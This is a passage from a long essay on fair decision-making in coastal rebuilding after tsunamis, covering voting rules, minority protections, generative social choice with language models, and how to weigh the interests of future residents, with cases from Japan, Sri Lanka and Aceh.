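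Du used invented ratings and real film ratings, which are much simpler than a dispute over a seawall. But if planning advisors behave similarly, one sentence in the commissioner's instructions could determine whether residents learn there was a choice of rule.

A short, honest report for the bay could read: "L has the most Borda points and the highest total score, but 65 of 100 households prefer W to it. W has the most first choices, but 60 households prefer R to it. R has the highest minimum score, but 75 households prefer L to it." The advisor could also say how much the scores would have to change for another plan to win.

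Many places would have an easier choice. If one plan beats every other plan head-to-head, the advisor should say so, even if a different plan has more Borda points. The advisor can usually drop a plan that every household ranks below some other available plan. If the same plan wins under every rule the parties take seriously, they don't need to agree on a rule.

The rules may produce different winners, so the commissioner should choose both a rule and whose answers to count before the survey. The worst-off rule is easier to defend when a plan could leave someone without a home or a livelihood, and the highest-total rule is easier to defend when everyone's gains and losses are small. First-choice voting has few advantages here because it ignores what 60 households think of the winning plan. Only one plan can go ahead in this bay, but a region with many walls to build could also divide the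 decisions among groups in proportion to their size.

The advisor can also look for a fourth plan, which no aggregation rule can do because it can only choose among the plans in the survey. Suppose the town builds L but offers uphill plots to families with small children. If those families then prefer this plan to W, and everyone else likes it as much as L, it beats W by 60 to 40 and R by 75 to 25, and nobody prefers the original L. Yuriage's final plan had a similar mix of raised land and homes further inland. Taxpayers might object to paying for the extra plots.

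## What minorities are owed

Whichever plan the bay chooses, some households will get one they didn't want. What the town owes them depends partly on how they lost.

A household may lose a single vote even when the count is fair. Thiri (2021) reports in *Uprooted by tsunami* that 68 percent of residents in Minamisanriku, a town in Miyagi, put safety first and wanted to move to higher ground. The other 32 percent had different opinions, and the town promoted group relocation. Someone in that 32 percent can fairly ask for reasons, and for help if they lose their home under the plan. But their opinion counted as much as anyone's, and they may be in the majority next time.

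A group that loses every vote has a stronger complaint than one that loses occasionally. The lawyer Lani Guinier, in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), described a puzzle from a children's magazine in which four children want to play tag and two want to play hide-and-seek. Her young son said they should play both, one after the other. If the children voted before each game instead, the two would never get to play hide-and-seek, even though every vote was fair. A fishing hamlet in a large city can likewise lose successive votes on the wall, the harbour road and the school. An advisor can't detect this pattern if it treats each decision separately, so it should keep a record of who lost the earlier ones.

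A plan can also go against the wishes of people whom nobody consulted. Because their views weren't counted, nobody can tell whether they were a minority.

### Who answered in Miyako

In July 2011 the city of Miyako, in Iwate, mailed a questionnaire about rebuilding to 6,644 households in and around the damaged areas. The city's results cover 3,200 replies, or 48 percent. Of the respondents, 2,172 were men, 814 were women and 214 did not state their sex. About 60 percent were 60 or older, and only 52 people were under 30.

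The city explained that it had asked one representative of each household to answer. About half of the households that replied had two or more generations, so one person often answered for several relatives.

The numbers became very small when officials divided the results by district. In Sakiyama, 36 of 85 households replied. Five of the respondents were women and one was under 30. Among households with damage, 11 wanted to live in the same place and nine wanted higher ground nearby. If a wife or grown-up child had filled in the form in two of those 11 households and chosen higher ground, the order would have reversed. Officials presented these figures at the district's first planning meeting.

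Weighting the answers by age would only partly correct this. If people under 30 made up a tenth of Miyako's adults, each of those 52 answers would count about six times. But a 25-year-old who heads a household may live very differently from one who lives with parents, and weighting can't supply the opinions of people who never got a form. Sending every adult a form would have been better. That may have been too much to ask of a city four months after the disaster, but the city could have sent individual forms to a small random sample.

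### Who had the hardest time

Missing answers matter most when the people who didn't respond are the ones the plan burdens most. *Challenges for Realizing “Communities Where No One Is Left Behind”*, from Japan's international development agency (JICA), reports that high-income households tended to rebuild early on their own, while older people and those with low incomes stayed longer in temporary housing. Many municipalities then allocated public housing by lottery, which separated neighbours who had got to know one another in temporary housing.

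By the end of 2020, police had recorded 196 people who died alone in Miyagi's public housing for disaster victims. Almost a third of the households there were older people living alone, so the figure doesn't show how many would have lived longer among their old neighbours. A private support group estimated in 2012 that 12,000 households in Ishinomaki were living in their own damaged homes. Officials could easily overlook these households because aid and information went mainly to evacuation centres and temporary housing.

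Thiri studied the recovery plans of 15 coastal municipalities in Miyagi and interviewed officials and residents. Families who relocated on their own because they could not wait for a group project got less support. Of 82 Minamisanriku households in temporary housing in a neighbouring city, only 21 went back. Younger people in temporary housing avoided speaking up in front of their elders, so a meeting there could have had the same skew as Miyako's forms. Much of Thiri's detail about daily life came from five main respondents in one town, which is enough evidence to identify these problems but not to measure how common they were.

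### Rights and vetoes

Rights can protect a minority of any size, even a single household. A right rules out certain outcomes no matter how many people want them, and a veto lets the person concerned decide whether a plan goes ahead.

Vetoes have a serious weakness. They usually belong to people who own something that others need, so they can protect owners at the expense of people who have less. In the Akahama district of Otsuchi, planners wanted to use newly raised land in the centre for public housing and relocation plots for residents whose old plots lay closer to the sea. Kamijo, Onodera and colleagues (2017), who helped to plan the district, report in *岩手県上閉伊郡大槌町赤浜地区の震災復興計画について* that owners in the raised area objected to having public housing near them, and that there was little spare land in any case. The planners gave up the idea, and households that had asked to live in the centre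 had to move to estates on higher ground.

Requiring unanimity can also slow rebuilding. Group relocation in Japan normally needs the consent of everyone in the district, according to Thiri, and it began as a way to move small communities away from floods. A few families can discuss a move until they all agree, but in a large district one refusal can keep hundreds of people in temporary housing.

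A town should grant few vetoes and rely more on rights to a decent minimum, such as a safe permanent home and, for people who make their living from the sea, usable access to it. An advisor could treat these rights as hard constraints. But they don't help a household that would lose its view but keep its home and job.

### The strongest complaint

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a way to compare such losses in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argued that people should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and different people's objections aren't added together. In Scanlon's example, a technician called Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station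 should free him at once, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

This reasoning would protect the livelihood of a few fishing families against a large inland majority. It is less convincing if the majority's gain is a lower risk of death. Suppose a taller wall reduces that risk by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 residents. Each resident has only a tiny complaint against a shorter wall, but on average one resident will die because of it.

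In the bay, the households scored the high wall (W), the low wall with raised land (L) and relocation (R) from 0 to 10. A household's complaint could be the difference between its score for the chosen plan and its score for its favourite:

| Plan | Strongest complaint | Households that have it | Sum of all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 35 fishing families | 450 |
| L | 8 | 25 families with small children | 320 |
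| R | 7 | 40 older householders | 420 |

The strongest complaint against R is weaker than the strongest complaint against any other option, so on this measure the bay should relocate. But relocating would spare 25 households a complaint of 8 by giving 40 others a complaint of 7 and the fishing families a complaint of 4. The objection from numbers is that it seems wrong to ignore how many people lose when their losses are almost as large.

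Scanlon accepted part of the objection. He thought a rescuer who can save either one stranger or five should save the five, because otherwise the additional people would make no difference to the decision. John Taurek had denied even this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Scanlon's answer applies more easily to equal harms than to nearly equal ones.

The result also depends on how the plans are compared. If the bay compares them two at a time and each time rejects the one that draws the strongest complaint, L beats W, R beats L and W beats R, a cycle like the one in majority voting.

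Complaints are probably most useful for finding severe losses that a total doesn't show. The bay could rule out W because people would lose their livelihood under it. The worst complaints against L and R are close, so the bay could then choose between those two by numbers, which would favour L.

### A share of the decisions

Proportional influence suits a group that keeps losing. If 30 percent of a city's residents disagree with the rest on each of ten similar projects, they get their way on none under majority voting, but would on about three under a proportional rule.

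The projects have to be comparable, however. Choosing the railings in three parks does little to compensate a hamlet for losing its harbour. One remedy is to let people save votes for decisions they care about, an idea the economist Alessandra Casella developed in *Storable Votes* (2005). A fishing hamlet could then skip the vote on railings and use several votes on the harbour.

Proportionality can also apply to a report on what people think. Suppose the report has room for *k* statements to represent *n* people. Justified representation requires that if any *n*/*k* people share a view, at least one of them approves of a statement in the report. In the bay of 100 households, a group needs 25 households to qualify when the report has four statements, so at least one of the 25 families with small children is guaranteed a statement it approves of. With three statements, a group needs 34 households,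 and the families may get no such statement.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a report can meet it by satisfying just one member of the group. In the bay, everyone in a group agrees completely, so a statement that suits one family suits them all. Real neighbours differ more, so a report could meet the guarantee and still leave the rest of the group dissatisfied.

### Writing statements for everyone

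*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write the statements, so people could get one that nobody had proposed.

Balanced justified representation is a stricter requirement that matches each person to one statement and gives every statement about the same number of people. A report with *k* statements for *n* people fails if some group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate another statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their assigned statement below that level.

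The language model writes statements for groups and predicts, from a person's survey answers, how highly they would rate a statement. The algorithm looks for the statement that would best satisfy *n*/*k* people, judged by the least satisfied of them. It adds that statement to the report, sets those people aside and repeats the search among the rest.

With four statements for the bay, one would go to 25 of the older householders, one to 25 of the fishing families, and one to all 25 families with small children. The fourth would have to suit the remaining 15 older householders and 10 fishing families. With three statements, the last would have to suit the families with small children and eight households from the other groups, so it might be vaguer than the families with small children would like.

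Fish and colleagues proved that the algorithm always meets their requirement if the model does both jobs perfectly. Suppose the algorithm ignored a large enough group. When it first set aside a member of that group, the whole group was still available, so it could have chosen the group's own statement. The statement it did choose must have been at least as good for everyone it set aside in that round, including that member, which contradicts the assumption that it ignored the group.

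A model can't always read everyone's answers at once. If it can read only an eighth of the participants' answers at a time, the worst cases require an impractical number of requests. Fish and colleagues showed that a random sample is enough when opinions have some structure, and that the sample doesn't have to grow with the population.

The researchers tried the method in August 2024. One hundred US residents wrote about abortion policy, and the algorithm used GPT-4o to turn their answers into five statements. Another 100 people rated these, along with five that GPT-4o had written when the researchers gave it all the answers and asked for a representative set. The researchers then matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

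| | Algorithm | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Felt "exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
| Felt "excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
| Felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest ignored group found (20 would be a failure) | 5 | 9 |

The algorithm's column has 84 people in its first two rows, which is impressive, but the simple request reached 78. The algorithm's main advantage is that its guarantee can be stated and checked. Many people also have settled opinions on abortion already, and they may find it harder to recognise their view of a wall they have never seen.

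In a sequel, also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the length of the whole report instead of the number of statements. If 100 households share 200 words, 25 of them can claim a 50-word statement. This protects majorities too. When nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, the nine get nine-tenths of the space, because giving both views equal space would mislead the reader.

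The sequel also allows for a model that makes mistakes. If its predictions can be wrong by one level on the rating scale, a group may get statements two levels worse than one it could have had. If the statements it writes get only 80 percent of the support that the best ones would, a group has to be 1.25 times as large to keep its guarantee. The bay's 25 families would then lose theirs, because they would need 32. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no method could do much better with an equally unreliable model.

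The researchers tested the system on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 6, the Bowling Green summary averaged 3.54, against 3.06 for the best of four simpler methods. They also checked it against 100 other statements, about 5 percent of which revealed an ignored group, compared with 13 to 37 percent for the simpler methods. For one set of drug reviews, the system's lead over two of the simpler methods could have been due to chance.

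However, nobody in Bowling Green rated the summary, and GPT-4o supplied both the statements and the scores. The researchers used a different prompt for scoring, and the scores correlated only weakly with the predictions behind the summary. That makes the test more independent, but it also suggests that at least one of the prompts predicted people's opinions poorly. A model may also reduce a group to a stereotype.

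Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't depend on the model. Participants propose their own statements, everyone votes on these and on the report's statements, and the commissioner adopts the report only if none of the proposals shows that it ignored a group. A town could do this at a public meeting. The check would still miss small groups with much at stake. Five fishing families among 100 households would be guaranteed a voice only if the report had at least 20 statements.

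### Two districts, two walls

A report can include four statements, but the wall can have only one height, even if a quarter of the households want a different one. Proportional representation in the report therefore ensures only that officials can read a minority's case before they choose the height.

Where there are many sea walls, neighbouring places can sometimes have different ones. Akahama had 938 residents before the tsunami, which left 93 dead or missing. In September 2011, Iwate Prefecture announced a wall height of 14.5 m for the bay. The next month a residents' group gave the mayor a 12-point plan and a model they had made. They wanted to keep the old height of 6.4 m and raise the land behind the wall. Akinobu Masumura (2024), a planning researcher, notes that the residents planned before the town did.

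The hired planners had been considering something similar, according to Kamijo and colleagues, and the town adopted the idea. A road raised to at least 14.3 m above sea level now works as a second barrier, with homes behind it.

Residents wanted the lower wall partly for safety, because the old wall had kept some of them from seeing the tsunami coming. Fishers told No. 1 Shimbun, the magazine of Tokyo's foreign correspondents' club, that a taller wall would make this worse. The prefecture and the residents therefore disagreed about what makes a place safe, as well as the view.

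The neighbouring district of Ando also had a 6.4 m wall before the disaster, but it accepted a 14.5 m one. MLIT records that the new wall there stands further inland. Nao Sakaguchi of Tohoku University interviewed 40 residents of the two districts to find out why they chose differently. In *防潮堤の高さを巡る住民の論理*, Sakaguchi points to the number of fishers, people's ties to the place, and above all Horaijima, which a tall wall would have hidden. Fishers pray for safety at this small island off Akahama as they head out to sea.

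If the two districts had voted together on one height, at least one of them would have lost. Separate walls let both get what they wanted, but this works only if a low wall doesn't let water into the district next door. Mountains surround Akahama, which presumably helps. On an open plain, one low stretch of wall could let water into every district. Dividing the coast also leaves a minority in each district, such as any Akahama residents who would have felt safer behind a 14.5 m wall.

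### Paying the people who lose

Akahama's plan treated residents unequally. Owners in the raised area could keep large plots, while plots in the relocation estates had to average about 330 square metres. The two programmes also paid different amounts towards moving and rebuilding. Otsuchi set up its own payments to narrow that gap.

Compensation like this is fairer than telling people that the plan is good for the town as a whole. It works best for losses that money can replace, such as moving costs or a season's income. A family that loses its neighbours or the place where its ancestors lived may reasonably say that no payment is enough. In that case, the town should look for something closer to what the family lost. In the bay, plots uphill would help the families with small children more than cash would.

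Rules for compensation can also create new minorities. In Ishinomaki, some people's houses were damaged, but not badly enough to qualify for public support, and some of these people were still living in the damaged houses ten years later. An advisor that drafts such rules should look for people who would narrowly miss qualifying for each category and estimate what they would lose.

### Opting out

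The fishing village of Moune, in Kesennuma, saw no need for a sea wall. It lost four people and 42 of its 55 houses in the 2011 tsunami, and the survivors moved to land 40 m above the sea, Asia Times reports. An oyster farmer there told reporters that the only way to survive a tsunami is to go higher, with or without a wall. *The towering sea wall legacy of Japan's 2011 tsunami* (Jakarta Post, 2021) presents Moune as one of the communities that refused to be cut off from the sea.

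The village could opt out easily because its residents had somewhere to go and no one else depended on its wall. A single household has less freedom, because if it refuses a group move and finds its own plot, it may lose some of the support its neighbours get. A town can justify part of this difference, since an estate is cheaper to serve than scattered houses, but a large gap penalises the household for its choice.

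After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, Sri Lanka's government gave coastal families hardly any choice. It banned them from rebuilding homes within 100 m of the sea in the south and west, and within 200 m in the north and east. Fishers faced having to move away from their boats, while hotels could stay in the same strip. *Post-Disaster Recovery Dilemmas* (Ingram, Franco and colleagues, 2006) criticises the policy for hurriedly trying to reduce one danger while putting people's livelihoods at risk.

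The government had reasons to treat hotels differently, since they bring in foreign money and guests in a solid building can take refuge upstairs. But hotel guests also face the risk of sleeping beside the sea, and a fisher could fairly ask to build a solid house with an upper floor. Scanlon's test is useful here because it requires a justification the government could give to the fisher. A height and strength standard for every building in the strip would have been easier to defend. The government later narrowed the zones, in places to as little as 35 m.

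### Small hamlets in Noto

The earthquake that struck Japan's Noto peninsula on 1 January 2024 cut off 24 districts with more than 3,000 people. Many of the hamlets were already small and ageing. Within days Ryuichi Yoneyama, a member of parliament and former governor of Niigata, argued that communities already hard to sustain should plan an organised move instead of rebuilding. In April a finance ministry advisory panel urged local governments to consider future upkeep and the option of concentrating settlements. Hiroshi Hase, the governor of Ishikawa, objected. Floods that September made the safety of some sites more doubtful.

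A proportional rule does nothing for a hamlet of eight households in a city of 10,000, because a report would need 1,250 statements to guarantee the hamlet one. The eight households would also lose any vote on whether to repair their road. Their complaint is much stronger than that of a taxpayer who pays slightly more, but the objection that more people could be helped elsewhere applies again if the same money could rehouse 80 families in town.

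The city could set a reasonable amount to spend on each household and let the hamlet choose how to use the money. Eight households might prefer a well and solar panels to a long water main and a power line, or might use the money to move together. The city would still owe them emergency access and an honest account of the danger, but it would not have to restore every service at any price.

In a place this small, each household's choice depends heavily on the others. If four of the eight leave, the rest may find it too hard to keep the road clear, even though every household would have stayed if the others had. If an advisor asks each household what it would do if its neighbours stayed, it should tell the whole hamlet the result before anyone has to decide. Otherwise every household may leave because it expects the others to.

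## Who can speak for future residents

The people who will live on the same coast in 50 years can't tell the city what they want, as even a hamlet of eight households can today. Others speak for them, sometimes on opposite sides of the same dispute.

Governor Murai defended Miyagi's seawalls partly on behalf of later generations. In July 2013 he told reporters that he had to protect people 100 and even 200 years from now. He said he did not want to look back from the next world and see a death that a wall would have prevented. In January 2014 he said his job was to listen to the people who will live 50 and 100 years from now as well as meet the needs of those living today.

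Young opponents of the walls also appealed to the future, including the high-school students who pleaded for more discussion in Koizumi. The mostly young committee at Ōya asked for a raised highway and a wide beach. The city official Sugawara recalls that its members met to think about their own future and their children's.

Later residents will presumably want both to survive a tsunami and to live somewhere worth staying, so each side was defending part of what they need. Neither side could ask them how much of one they would give up for the other. Murai also argued that the rebuilding grants would end within a few years and the prefecture could not afford the walls from its own budget, so a later generation that wanted a wall would probably have to do without. But building a wall is also hard to undo, because a generation that wanted its beach back would have to pay for the demolition,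 and the sand might not return.

### Onagawa

In Onagawa, older people handed much of the planning to the younger residents who would live with the result longest. The disaster killed 827 of the town's roughly 10,000 residents and destroyed about 70 percent of its homes. Local business people launched a reconstruction council a month later. *The Mayor of Onagawa Town Speaks* (Sakanaka, 2016) reports, from an interview with the mayor, Yoshiaki Suda, that the over-60s told younger residents to take the lead. They said they did not know whether they would be alive in 20 years, but the young would be. They promised to support and shield the young without interfering.

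Suda, who was 39 when he took office in November 2011, asked, "For whom are we rebuilding?" The New York Times' *As Japan Works to Patch Itself Up, A Rift Between Generations Opens* (2012) reported that the town's many older residents still had the votes, money and influence, but that the town had no future unless it attracted people his age and younger.

The working group that planned the new centre had members ranging in age from their twenties to their seventies. Suda also held about 200 public meetings and answered residents himself. He doubted that a mayor could do this in a larger city such as Ishinomaki, and he was not sure it had been the best approach even in Onagawa.

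The town built no high seawall. In *Rebuilding Onagawa* (Kikuchi, 2015), Suda explains that workers cut building sites out of the hills and used the soil to raise the centre and other low ground. They hit so much bedrock that they began blasting in May 2015. By June the town had finished 250 of its 1,000 planned public homes. The railway station had reopened in March, and a shopping street followed in December, which some residents thought was the wrong order. In early 2016, 36 percent of Onagawa's households had rebuilt or received land, compared with about half in Miyagi as a whole.

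This delay was hardest on older people, because five years in temporary housing is a larger share of the life they have left. A business owner of 65 can accept the delay for the sake of the young, but not on behalf of a neighbour of 85 who only wants a flat.

The same conflict arose over the fishing villages on the town's peninsulas and islands. Merging them would have made roads and pipes cheaper for later taxpayers, and a larger village might have lasted longer. But fishers objected to leaving their harbours. Onagawa ended up with a compact centre but planned public housing at 34 sites, a lot for a town of its size to maintain.

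The town's population had fallen by 30 percent by mid-2015, and Suda put it at 6,800 early the next year. He called the rate of decline the worst in the country. The decline shows that nobody could assume the future residents would be there. It doesn't show that the young planners chose badly, because so many people had died or lost their homes, and Suda expected the town to shrink even without a tsunami.

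People in their thirties and forties can speak well for residents over the next few decades because they will live with the results. They are less able to speak for the residents of 2110, because they know no more about those people than their own parents do.

### Children, incomers and the unborn

A city can ask today's children for their opinions. Rebuilding can take so long that they are adults by the time it ends. A child who was 10 when the tsunami struck was about 20 when the beach at Ōya reopened.

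People who will move in later are harder to consult. Many are alive now, but they live elsewhere and don't know they will move. A planner can only forecast who will come, for instance from rents and jobs.

People not yet born have no preferences, and the plan partly determines who will be born. Planners can still identify some of their interests. Nobody knows whether a resident of 2080 will care about the harbour view, but that person will need a way to escape a wave and will be worse off with a large repair bill.

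### Who moved into the rebuilt houses of Banda Aceh

Forecasts about newcomers can be badly wrong. The December 2004 tsunami levelled nearly half of Banda Aceh, Indonesia, and aid agencies rebuilt most houses on their old plots so that survivors could go home. *Socio-economic consequences of post-disaster reconstruction in hazard-exposed areas* (McCaughey, Daly and colleagues, 2018) examines who lived there about ten years later, using a survey of 756 households, interviews with officials and village leaders, and a comparison of property prices and poverty rates across the city.

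Nearly all the rebuilt houses had occupants, but only half of the residents were survivors. In *A society divided by reconstruction*, Rüegg (2018) reports that more than 40 percent were newcomers. Most of these were lower-income renters who had not witnessed the tsunami. Survivors who could afford it had moved inland and rented out their new houses.

| | Tsunami-affected area | Inland area |
|---|---|---|
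| Estimated poverty rate, 2003 | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Estimated poverty rate, 2014 | 27.1% | 15.3% |
| House price, 2000–2003 (million rupiah) | 291 | 366 |
| House price, 2010–2015 (million rupiah) | 178 | 436 |
| Yearly rent, 2000–2003 (million rupiah) | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Yearly rent, 2010–2015 (million rupiah) | 5.7 | 10.0 |

The prices are adjusted for inflation, and the gaps between the two areas before the tsunami were small enough to be due to chance. The poverty rates count the households that officials granted poverty status, so a change in official practice could affect them. But such a change would probably have also raised the inland rate, which was almost the same in 2014 as in 2003.

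Few households could choose where to live. Aid agencies typically offered landowners a house on their own plot and people without land a house in a relocation complex outside their community. Only 9 percent of the households surveyed in the affected villages could have relocated outside the tsunami area, and only 2 percent of those in the complexes could have gone back. McCaughey and colleagues recommend letting each household choose, as Indonesia's government had originally proposed. But local authorities had no money to buy land, and donors wanted quick results.

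Rebuilding in place still suited many people. In *Back home or not*, Piguet (2018) notes that satisfied returnees occupied 40 percent of the aid houses, and warns that housing markets elsewhere might react differently.

If survivors had been able to choose, the agencies would have built fewer houses near the sea, and fewer poor newcomers would live in danger. But those newcomers would also have lost access to rents 43 percent below the inland level, so the city would have had to offer them affordable housing elsewhere. Hardly any of them needed to live by the shore, and a planner who assumed that future residents would be fishers would have been wrong about almost all of them. Fishing was the main income of 1.9 percent of newcomer households, while 65 percent lived mainly from business, including market stalls and cottage industry.

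Newcomers also need more warning than survivors. In ABC News' *Indonesians mark 2 decades since the tragic tsunami*, the sociologist Siti Ikramatoun says that people who have been through a tsunami may anticipate the next one by instinct, but people without that experience won't know what to do. A ban on housing, like the one in Kesennuma's hazard zone, protects newcomers without anyone having to predict who they will be. But it also keeps out survivors who know the danger and would rather go home.

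### People who would not otherwise exist

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a puzzle about future people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a town builds a high wall, and a woman born there in 2060 complains that it ruined the shore. If the town had moved uphill instead, her parents might never have met, and even if they had, a child conceived a month later would have been someone else. Without the wall, she would probably never have existed. As long as her life is worth living, the wall has not made her worse off, so it is hard to say whom it harmed.

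This is the non-identity problem. It doesn't arise for today's children or for future newcomers who are already alive, because they exist whatever the town decides.

Parfit replied by comparing outcomes instead of individuals. If the same number of people would live under either plan, the worse plan is the one whose people would have worse lives, even though they would be different people. A town can use this principle to reject a plan that would leave its residents of 2060 poor and unsafe. But rebuilding plans can also change how many people there are. Suppose one plan leads to 5,000 residents with a quality of life of 6 out of 10, and another to 3,000 with a quality of 8. The first plan has the higher total (30,000 against 24,000), but the second has the higher average. Parfit looked for a theory that would settle such cases and did not find one. The difficulty is smaller for a town than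 for the world, since under the second plan many of the other 2,000 people would live somewhere else.

James Woodward argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) that an act can violate a person's rights without leaving that person worse off overall. If a city approves a housing estate with no escape route, it wrongs whoever lives there in 2060, even if they would never have been born without the estate. Parfit replied to arguments like this that someone who is glad to be alive might waive the right. But the city can't rely on that in advance. It also doesn't need to know who the residents will be, since building codes already protect whoever is in the building.

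Woodward's approach is more useful for an AI planning advisor because it produces standards the advisor can check, such as a safe route uphill from every home and repairs the town can afford. But these are minimum standards, and a plan with a wall and a plan with a beach might both meet them. Murai was right that people born long after his death have a claim on the plan, but the advisor can't tell from that claim which plan to choose.

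### What a future loss is worth today

A commissioner also has to compare losses in the distant future with costs now. Economists usually do this with a discount rate *r*, so that a loss of *D* in *t* years counts as *D*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ today. At a rate of 4 percent, a loss 100 years away counts for about 2 percent of the same loss now, compared with 37 percent at a rate of 1 percent.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a tsunami that would cause a loss of *D*, and that a wall would prevent this loss. The wall then prevents an expected loss of 0.01*D* a year. At a discount rate of *r*, that protection is worth 0.01*D*/*r* today if it continues indefinitely, which is 0.25*D* at 4 percent and 1.0*D* at 1 percent. A wall that costs 0.5*D* is therefore worth building at 1 percent but not at 4 percent.

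The calculation assumes that the town stays the same size. If what the wall protects shrinks by 2 percent a year, the value falls to 0.01*D*/(*r* + 0.02), and the wall fails at both rates. It also fails at both if the town stays the same size but the wall lasts only 50 years:

| Value today of the losses prevented | At 4% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Stable town, wall lasts indefinitely | 0.25*D* | 1.00*D* |
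| Stable town, wall lasts 50 years | 0.21*D* | 0.39*D* |
| Town shrinks by 2% a year, wall lasts indefinitely | 0.17*D* | 0.33*D* |

A population decline of 2 percent a year is realistic. According to Sugawara, Kesennuma lost about 24 percent of its population between the disaster and 2024. That works out to almost exactly 2 percent a year, though the figure includes the people the tsunami killed. Matanle, Littler and Slay (2019) report in *Imagining Disasters in the Era of Climate Change* that the population of Taro, an Iwate town that is now part of Miyako, has more than halved since the 1960s.

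A wall that lasts indefinitely needs upkeep, and a low discount rate makes future upkeep count for more too. If upkeep costs 1 percent of the building price each year, it adds 0.5*D* to the cost at a discount rate of 1 percent, for a total of 1.0*D*. Even in a stable town, the wall then only breaks even. In a town that shrinks by 2 percent a year, about 36 percent of the people remain after 50 years, and each pays 2.7 times as much towards the same upkeep.

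Japan's land ministry has long used a standard discount rate of 4 percent for public works, and since 2023 its guidelines have let evaluators also show results at 1 and 2 percent for comparison. At 4 percent, benefits to the people of the next century, whom Murai wanted to protect, would count for almost nothing. His argument holds only if the rate is low and enough people keep living behind the seawalls.

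Economists often write the discount rate as *r* = δ + η*g*, where δ is the discount on later welfare merely because it comes later, *g* is the growth rate of people's consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer. Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) called discounting later enjoyments merely for being later "ethically indefensible". If δ is zero, the only reason left in the formula to discount the future is that later people will be richer. With η at 1.5, the rate is 3 percent if consumption grows by 2 percent a year and zero if it doesn't grow. Planners in an ageing town that is losing its shops can't assume that later residents will be richer.

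People usually defend a higher rate by saying the money could earn a return elsewhere. If investments return 4 percent, a town that skipped the wall and invested the 0.5*D* could leave later residents more than the wall would have saved them. This argument holds only if someone invests the money and keeps it for those residents. The grants were for rebuilding, so Miyagi could not have put them in a fund for 2060.

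The wall also cost the prefecture much less than 0.5*D*, because national taxpayers covered most of the construction through grants. In September 2012 Murai called the grants the greatest chance to build. An advisor working for the prefecture might agree with him at any discount rate, so it should also show the cost to the country and the upkeep that local people will inherit.

Matanle and colleagues raise another problem with defending a wall for the sake of later generations. They found that the government's published recommendations after 2011 made no allowance for sea-level rise from global warming. A wall just high enough to stop a given wave today will stop less of it when the sea is higher. An earlier generation in Taro began a great wall in 1934, after a tsunami had killed about a third of the town's people. By 1978 the town had 2.4 km of walls, 10 to 13.7 m high, which the 2011 tsunami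 overwhelmed.

### Speaking as the future

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed asking some living people to speak for later generations when decisions are made, an approach he calls Future Design. Saijo (2019) recalls in *Future Design* that he first imagined a "Ministry of the Future" that would negotiate with the present generation, and then learned from a colleague that the Iroquois had long considered decisions from the perspective of the seventh generation.

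Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea on 180 students at a Japanese university. Each group of three represented a generation and had up to ten minutes to choose between two sums of money to share. The first group in a chain could take ¥3,600 or ¥2,700. If it took the larger sum, both options shrank by ¥900 for every later group. If it took the smaller one, the next group had the same choice. Each chain had five groups that chose and a sixth that only received what the others had left.

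In seven of the 12 chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. This person still got a share of the group's own money, so the role brought no financial reward.

| | With a future representative | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the smaller sum | 21 of 35 (60%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Same, when all three members were prosocial | 8 of 14 | 7 of 16 |
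| Same, when at least one was not | 13 of 21 | 0 of 9 |
| Average length of discussion | 351 seconds | 211 seconds |

"Prosocial" members were those who, in a separate questionnaire, tended to care about others' gains and equal shares. The representative seems to have made the most difference in groups that were less generous to begin with. Other members' opinions changed too. Just before the decision, 54 percent of those whose opinion was clear favoured the smaller sum, compared with 28 percent in groups without a representative.

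By the sixth generation, each option had lost an average of ¥1,800 in the chains with representatives and ¥3,240 in the others. That is a substantial benefit, but only one of the seven chains chose the smaller sum all five times. Each group could also see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 groups provide weaker evidence than 60 independent trials would.

Kamijo and colleagues name other limits of the experiment. The students may have tried to please the professors who ran it. They could also see the next "generation" in the waiting room, which is not possible with the residents of 2080. And one person has more influence in a group of three than in a public meeting of a hundred.

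The game also leaves out the hardest part of the representative's role, which is working out what future residents would want. Everyone in the game knew that later groups would want more money, so the representative only had to argue for it. Someone who speaks for Koizumi's future residents has to decide whether they would prefer the wall or the beach, and a person who already wants the wall can easily imagine that future residents would be grateful for it.

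The town of Yahaba, in Iwate, was the first to put Future Design into practice. Some residents discussed the town's future as people of the present and others as residents of 2060, and the groups then negotiated. The exercise is closer to real planning than a game about yen, and it may make people think about pipes and school buildings that will wear out after they are gone. It can't show whether the residents of 2060 would agree with their representatives. In a rebuilding dispute, it would be sensible to include both supporters and opponents of the wall in the future group. If both sides make the same demand as residents of 2060, such as a safe road uphill, that demand is probably not a present-day preference in disguise.

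### Language models in the role

A language model can also play an imagined resident. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that transcribes a discussion as it happens and generates comments from the perspective of people missing from it. In a trial with a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability, participants and facilitators found that the tool started new discussions and raised points they had not considered. They also found some of the comments too general and worried about relying on AI to understand other people's perspectives.

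Others have used models to portray people of the future. EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes a European Commission workshop in which participants used AI to converse with imagined young people from 2040. As part of the exercise, they searched four backpacks presented as having been left behind by citizens of that year. Someone who will be 25 in 2040 was about 11 when the workshop took place, so the organisers could have invited children who will be young adults in 2040.

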